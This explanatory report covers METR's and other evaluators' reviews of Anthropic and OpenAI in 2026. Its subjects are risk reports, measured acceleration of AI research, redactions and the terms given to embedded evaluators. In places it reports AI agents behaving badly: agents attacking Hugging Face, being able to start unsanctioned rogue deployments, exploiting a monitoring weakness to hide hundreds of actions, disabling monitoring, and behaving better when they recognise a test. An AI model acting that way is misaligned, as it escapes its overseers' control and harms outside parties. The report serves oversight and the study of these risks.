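Anthropic published a second review on the same day, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work. As employees, they know how Anthropic trains its models and can easily ask colleagues follow-up questions. But Anthropic pays them and decides what they may publish. Unlike the devil's advocates in Israeli intelligence, they were free to agree with the report, so their agreement could be some evidence that the report was right.

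METR has some independence from AI companies. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. A company that disliked a review could refuse to let METR do the next one, so METR has some reason to be polite.

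### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR read an unredacted version, which included five passages hidden from the public, and again agreed with the conclusion. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, a set of tests for signs that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

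A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may behave better during the test. A good result is then weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

This suspicion has a simple statistical basis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assessment caught eight kinds of misbehaviour, and that people outside it found five kinds, two of which the assessment had also caught. The assessment then probably catches about 40% of such kinds, which implies that there are about 20 in all. Together the two groups have found 11, so about nine remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that all kinds are equally easy to find. It would be too low if some were hard for everyone to find, as they presumably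 would be in a model that hides its aims.

METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when the model was released. Several uneventful weeks are weak evidence about rare disasters, as NASA found with the shuttle. They are better evidence that a model lacks a dramatic new ability, since thousands of people would have been trying to find one.

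Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed this too, but recommended that people read its review of the original. That is sensible, because the original shows what Anthropic was willing to publish before an outsider had criticised it.

Anthropic's new safety policy, also from February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also made a rather soft promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough public reviews by outsiders.

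The first report under this policy had a section on automated research and development. A model that could do research by itself might speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

In May METR agreed with this conclusion but wrote that the evidence was "inadequate to establish this." It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had known only what was in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating an important field since its release.

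Much of Anthropic's case had rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. For example, if all 15 people in a sample answer no to a yes-or-no question, up to 18% of their colleagues might still say yes (at 95% confidence). A yes-or-no question about whether a model can replace a researcher would also miss a model's ability to do a third of a researcher's work.

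Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was most likely an honest error, though it favoured Anthropic's conclusion. An outsider found it only because they had seen more than the summary.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had treated full automation as the point where the danger begins. AI can speed up research a great deal while people still run every project. If this doubles the speed of progress, a company has half as long to find out whether each model is safe.

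Anthropic revised this section as well. METR had seen a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the revised version, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion was true as far as anyone can tell, but the report was overstated because it expressed more confidence than its evidence could justify.

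### The risk report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second regular report, which was 186 pages long and covered February to July, on 14 August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four risk ratings had worsened, although none was above "low". The rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low". The other rating that worsened concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had taken 11 months to notice a gap in the classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

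In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst information.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before. Its best tests had become too easy to show how close its models were to the level that worried it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

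Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at a doubling of its research speed, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. An estimate slightly below two therefore spares Anthropic a good deal of work, so an outsider should check it.

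METR reviewed the report in two parts. METR's *Updates* page dates its review of the section on misaligned models to 20 October. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low, much as in March.

METR's review of the section on research followed on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It had read the public report, a private version and other nonpublic data. KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

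### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

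METR's central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index is useful for measuring trends because it can keep rising after the best models have mastered the easier benchmarks. METR plotted each model's index against time, fit one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in a year as it used to make in two, with a range of 18 months to almost three years.

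The measured speedup depends on where the first line ends. Anthropic had done a similar calculation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of about 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of more than four. The later break left only a few months for the second line, so a single strong model could make it very steep. METR's estimate is much steadier because it had a full year of data after its break, but choosing a break after seeing the chart tends to exaggerate the bend.

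METR also had three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. These models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single large jump and that progress then continued at its old pace. thezvi thinks this argument was valid until the unreleased models appeared on the chart. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

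METR's figure across all developers was lower, probably in part because the public data omits other companies' unreleased models. A single company's trend line can also steepen as it catches up with its rivals, even if the best model in the world isn't improving any faster.

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the points around the lines. METR itself thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

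METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make the finding a little more credible, since the researchers weren't trying to confirm what they already believed.

### Why METR discounted the claims of 12-fold productivity

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

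| Evidence | Date | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of 130 employees | March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Their own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview |
| Code merged per day | April to June 2026 | 8 times | Amount of code per contributor compared with 2021–2024 |
| Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 times | Their own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model |
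| Capabilities index | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times | Growth in test scores compared with the earlier rate |

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and one employee's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress. Suppose half the time in a typical project is spent waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If AI makes all the remaining work 12 times as fast, the project takes 54% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.85 times. An employee could therefore be right about the factor of 12 while the company's progress less than doubles.

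The employees may also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment described by METR (2025), experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI tools than on tasks where they were not, yet they thought AI was making them faster.

Those were the tools of early 2025, and newer ones are far better. In a second experiment, METR (2026) measured a speedup of only about 4% among newly recruited programmers, with a margin of error that included no effect. METR thought the true speedup could be much larger for the programmers and tasks that were kept out of the experiment. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, an experiment that takes it away half the time will mostly measure people who gain less.

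The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and thought the true figure in the March survey was somewhat below four.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that the code figure implies a large gain. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded under every economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. A standard economic formula illustrates this kind of argument. If coding makes up a share *a* of the value of research, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*a*. Output doubles when *a* is one-third and almost triples when it is one-half.

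The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase is fourfold, and output rises by only 59% when *a* is one-third. AI models tend to write long-winded code, so padding could easily account for the disagreement.

METR was also consistent in how it treated staff polls. In May, it gave little weight to a survey that Anthropic's February report had used as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. It gave just as little weight to the October polls, which pointed the other way. A reviewer who wanted to alarm people or please Anthropic would have accepted whichever result suited that aim.

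### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed." But the figure of 1.9 measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving for any reason, whereas Anthropic's August claim was about how much faster AI had made its research.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it. Progress had become 1.9 times as fast, an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just below Anthropic's threshold. METR would not have been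 surprised if progress had become 3 times as fast, in which case the figure for AI alone would be 2.6, well above the threshold.

The two claims are also hard to compare because they cover different dates. METR's estimate is for October, while Anthropic's statement was about models it had by July, and AI's contribution had been growing over the year. Anthropic may have been right that AI had not yet doubled its speed in July, though if so, it would have been right only briefly. Its public report could still understate the acceleration, as METR found, because a company can correctly report that it is below a threshold while giving a poor idea of how close it is.

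An early-warning threshold is supposed to leave time to prepare. The range of reasonable estimates now includes the threshold, so waiting for proof that Anthropic has crossed it would use up that time. Starting the safeguards at the low end of the range would be more prudent, even if that turns out to be a few months early.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no evidence of a significant one, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

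### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

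These rights prevent some kinds of deception, because Anthropic could not soften METR's conclusions or hide that something was missing. But a reader who doubts a conclusion has no way to check it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the hidden evidence. Even a reader who trusts METR can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted the same evidence differently.

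The redactions affect some findings much more than others. The estimate of 1.9 is based on test scores and a method that METR could describe, and other researchers can compare it with the trend in public models. The 80% share for AI is much harder to assess because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which METR was unsure of even with all the evidence. The public therefore has the least evidence about whether progress will keep getting faster, which is the most important question.

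Anthropic told METR it was redacting confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster and worsen the risks that worry METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

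The safety argument is serious, since an account of which methods saved the most work, or a list of the bottlenecks that Anthropic had looked for and not found, would be valuable to any competitor. But the commercial argument justifies exactly the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage because it was dangerous, valuable or embarrassing. METR was able to defend the redactions in the 2025 report based on Anthropic's public reasons. This time it reported that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence.

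Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. It isn't obvious whether this would push the company to overstate or understate its progress. Investors like to hear that products are improving twice as fast as before, but they may not welcome news that the company has reached a threshold requiring expensive safeguards. Its chief executive had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

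Someone other than Anthropic's competitors could read the full report. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. A regulator or a committee bound to secrecy could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence and whether each redaction was necessary, without giving anybody a guide to faster research. (McCandlish presented the study as an example of why Anthropic wants embedded evaluators, though it was separate from that programme.)

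He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Anthropic can release as much of its own evidence as it likes. If that includes data it made METR remove, the danger of helping competitors can't have been the whole reason for the removal.

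## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR based its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports largely on documents and answers that Anthropic gave it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, may come across evidence that nobody there thought to share. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit such evaluators, but on very different terms.

### A pilot that companies could leave silently

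For a month from mid-February 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started one, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

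METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which nonpublic facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its nonpublic information. It could therefore read METR's private findings before deciding whether to appear in the public report, so companies with bad results could be missing from it. METR names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others started and withdrew.

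The companies could also redact or anonymise nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers.

METR openly said that it had accepted these terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies. This dependence affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Cutting weak claims is ordinary editing, but METR might well have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

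### Two visits to OpenAI

In July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. They initially got two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material to review in that time that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they admitted was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

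From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also had one researcher each test how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

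OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether it is complete. The summary is still among the few published findings by evaluators who worked inside OpenAI, and they found flaws that someone testing only the public version of ChatGPT could not have found.

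### The promises of September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and this pledge is much weaker than Altman's. A company could arguably satisfy it by hiring a firm to spend a week reading documents the company picked.

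On 14 October METR proposed, as minimum conditions, that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It thought evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators.

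Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

### What METR may do inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal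 approval, when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. If the categories really are narrow, these terms should prevent redactions as heavy as those in METR's acceleration study.

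METR had the right to describe redactions, but it wrote in the acceleration study that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

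SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's tier means that Anthropic could block a critical review on a subject where the company had taken 11 months to notice a gap in its filters. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once SecureBio finished the review.

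Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold none of its shares and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet that standard. But it also earns money by installing Claude for clients, which gives it a reason not to find Claude dangerous.

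### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research is to test four claims about attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert their developers' control: that training gave the models no incentive to make such attempts, that strong tests don't provoke them, that none have happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind them would be detectable. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed limits on access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones reported, that the alignment assessment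 would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, to help with monitoring and debugging. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

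The best-known terms are those of METR at Anthropic and of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's own tests of finished models' alignment |
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
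| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Only employees OpenAI has selected, though Apollo can suggest others | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
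| Right to describe the limits | Can publicly challenge redactions | Can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions | Can say what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Slack messages can show what employees thought of a test before anyone wrote it up.

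Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but that it can't publish any results about that model. This restriction could matter more than the redactions because the public will learn least about unreleased models, the kind that has caused the most trouble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on such models.

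The unredacted version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain to that committee if OpenAI denies it access or redacts too much. Board members therefore get independent information about models that OpenAI hasn't released, which is useful even if nobody outside the company sees it.

Transluce, like METR, takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing for the pilot and provides equipment.

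Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a team that helps debug a company's training runs is partly assessing its own work.

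### What evaluators may learn from employees

Employees often know about problems that aren't in any report. If 100 people work on a training run and five of them know that a safety test went wrong, an evaluator who interviews ten people at random has a 42% chance of talking to at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero without hiding any documents. It may do so innocently, by choosing senior people who are good at explaining things.

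At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can still approach the evaluators. But Apollo must then inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to have one. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it on their word alone. It needs either a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct (an attestation) or enough evidence to establish the point independently. For example, if an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend and OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it finds none, it can say only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits its conclusions.

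This rule is defensible because an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour about another team, and because a company risks more by signing a false statement than an engineer does by making a careless remark. But the rule is strictest when the only evidence is somebody's word, which is when an evaluator most needs to hear from employees.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. This right is an improvement on the summer, when evaluators couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions. But it works only if readers notice the disclosures, and a newspaper summary of a long report may well leave them out.

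### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

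Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the post as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

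Balesni, who said he had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said that people could now lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

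OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had described in a public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

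It isn't established what information the three allegedly mishandled, whether any of it reached METR, or whether the rules they are accused of breaking were clear. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job was to talk to METR could have told METR something the company had not cleared, and OpenAI could have seen this as a serious breach while he saw it as part of his job.

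Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't cut METR off, since METR is one of the four assessors announced in November. But the three also warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up, which could happen whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who has read Korbak's account will probably hesitate to tell an evaluator anything a manager hasn't approved.

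### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's "employee-like access" had been "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." He has an obvious grievance, but others agreed. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack. Mother Jones argued that no truly independent investigation would give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed this.)

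The best evidence about the evaluators' access comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Its account is more credible because it had little reason to play down an agreement it had just signed.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that it was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both statements may be true, but Altman himself chose the comparison with employees, and a company doesn't need an industry standard to know that its employees can message each other. Anthropic also gave METR roughly the access it had promised within five weeks.

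OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it has not definitely broken the promise. Transluce expects to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but thought the terms plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. The phrase "employee-like access" overstates what evaluators can do at OpenAI now.

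### The case for keeping secrets

The companies fear that an evaluator could carry proprietary information to a rival. This is plausible because METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who learns at one company that an expensive experiment failed can't easily forget it at the next, even if they never mention it.

METR's researchers embedded at Anthropic work separately from their METR colleagues, and even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team learns. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

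These precautions leave open what evaluators may publish. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. Suppose a company has found a way of rewarding models that makes them much better at long tasks but also teaches them to hide mistakes. An evaluator couldn't fully explain the danger without describing the method. In its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI still decides what counts as intellectual property or a security risk.

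Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than outsiders do. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators. Examiners can also keep the trade secrets they see confidential, because they report to an authority that can act on their findings. METR and Apollo report to no such authority, so publication is their main way of putting pressure on a company.

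### How much assurance these arrangements could give

Brundage and colleagues use four levels of assurance to describe how much an audit's conclusions should be trusted. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. Each level requires more evidence than the one below it. Auditors can accept some of the company's statements and records at the lower levels, but at the highest they would have to be able to detect faked or omitted records.

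Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would probably belong at the bottom of this scale, because Transluce examines a selection of tests and models that OpenAI has approved. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to the second level, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Neither could rule out deliberate deception, because evaluators who ask for all the results of a test still rely on the company to supply them all, unless they can search its systems directly.

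A common scale of assurance levels would make it harder to call a brief inspection an audit. It would also help lawmakers, who will otherwise have to decide case by case how thorough a compulsory audit must be. But an evaluator's contract may promise a level that the work doesn't reach. For example, Apollo may find in its second month that it needs to see a different training run, and OpenAI can refuse. An assurance level should therefore describe the access the evaluator actually got.

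An honest company may still be unable to provide complete records. Agents inside OpenAI have been able to disable monitoring, so an evaluator there has to consider that the models being assessed may have altered the evidence. Asking OpenAI's staff to vouch for the evidence won't help if they don't know whether it was altered.
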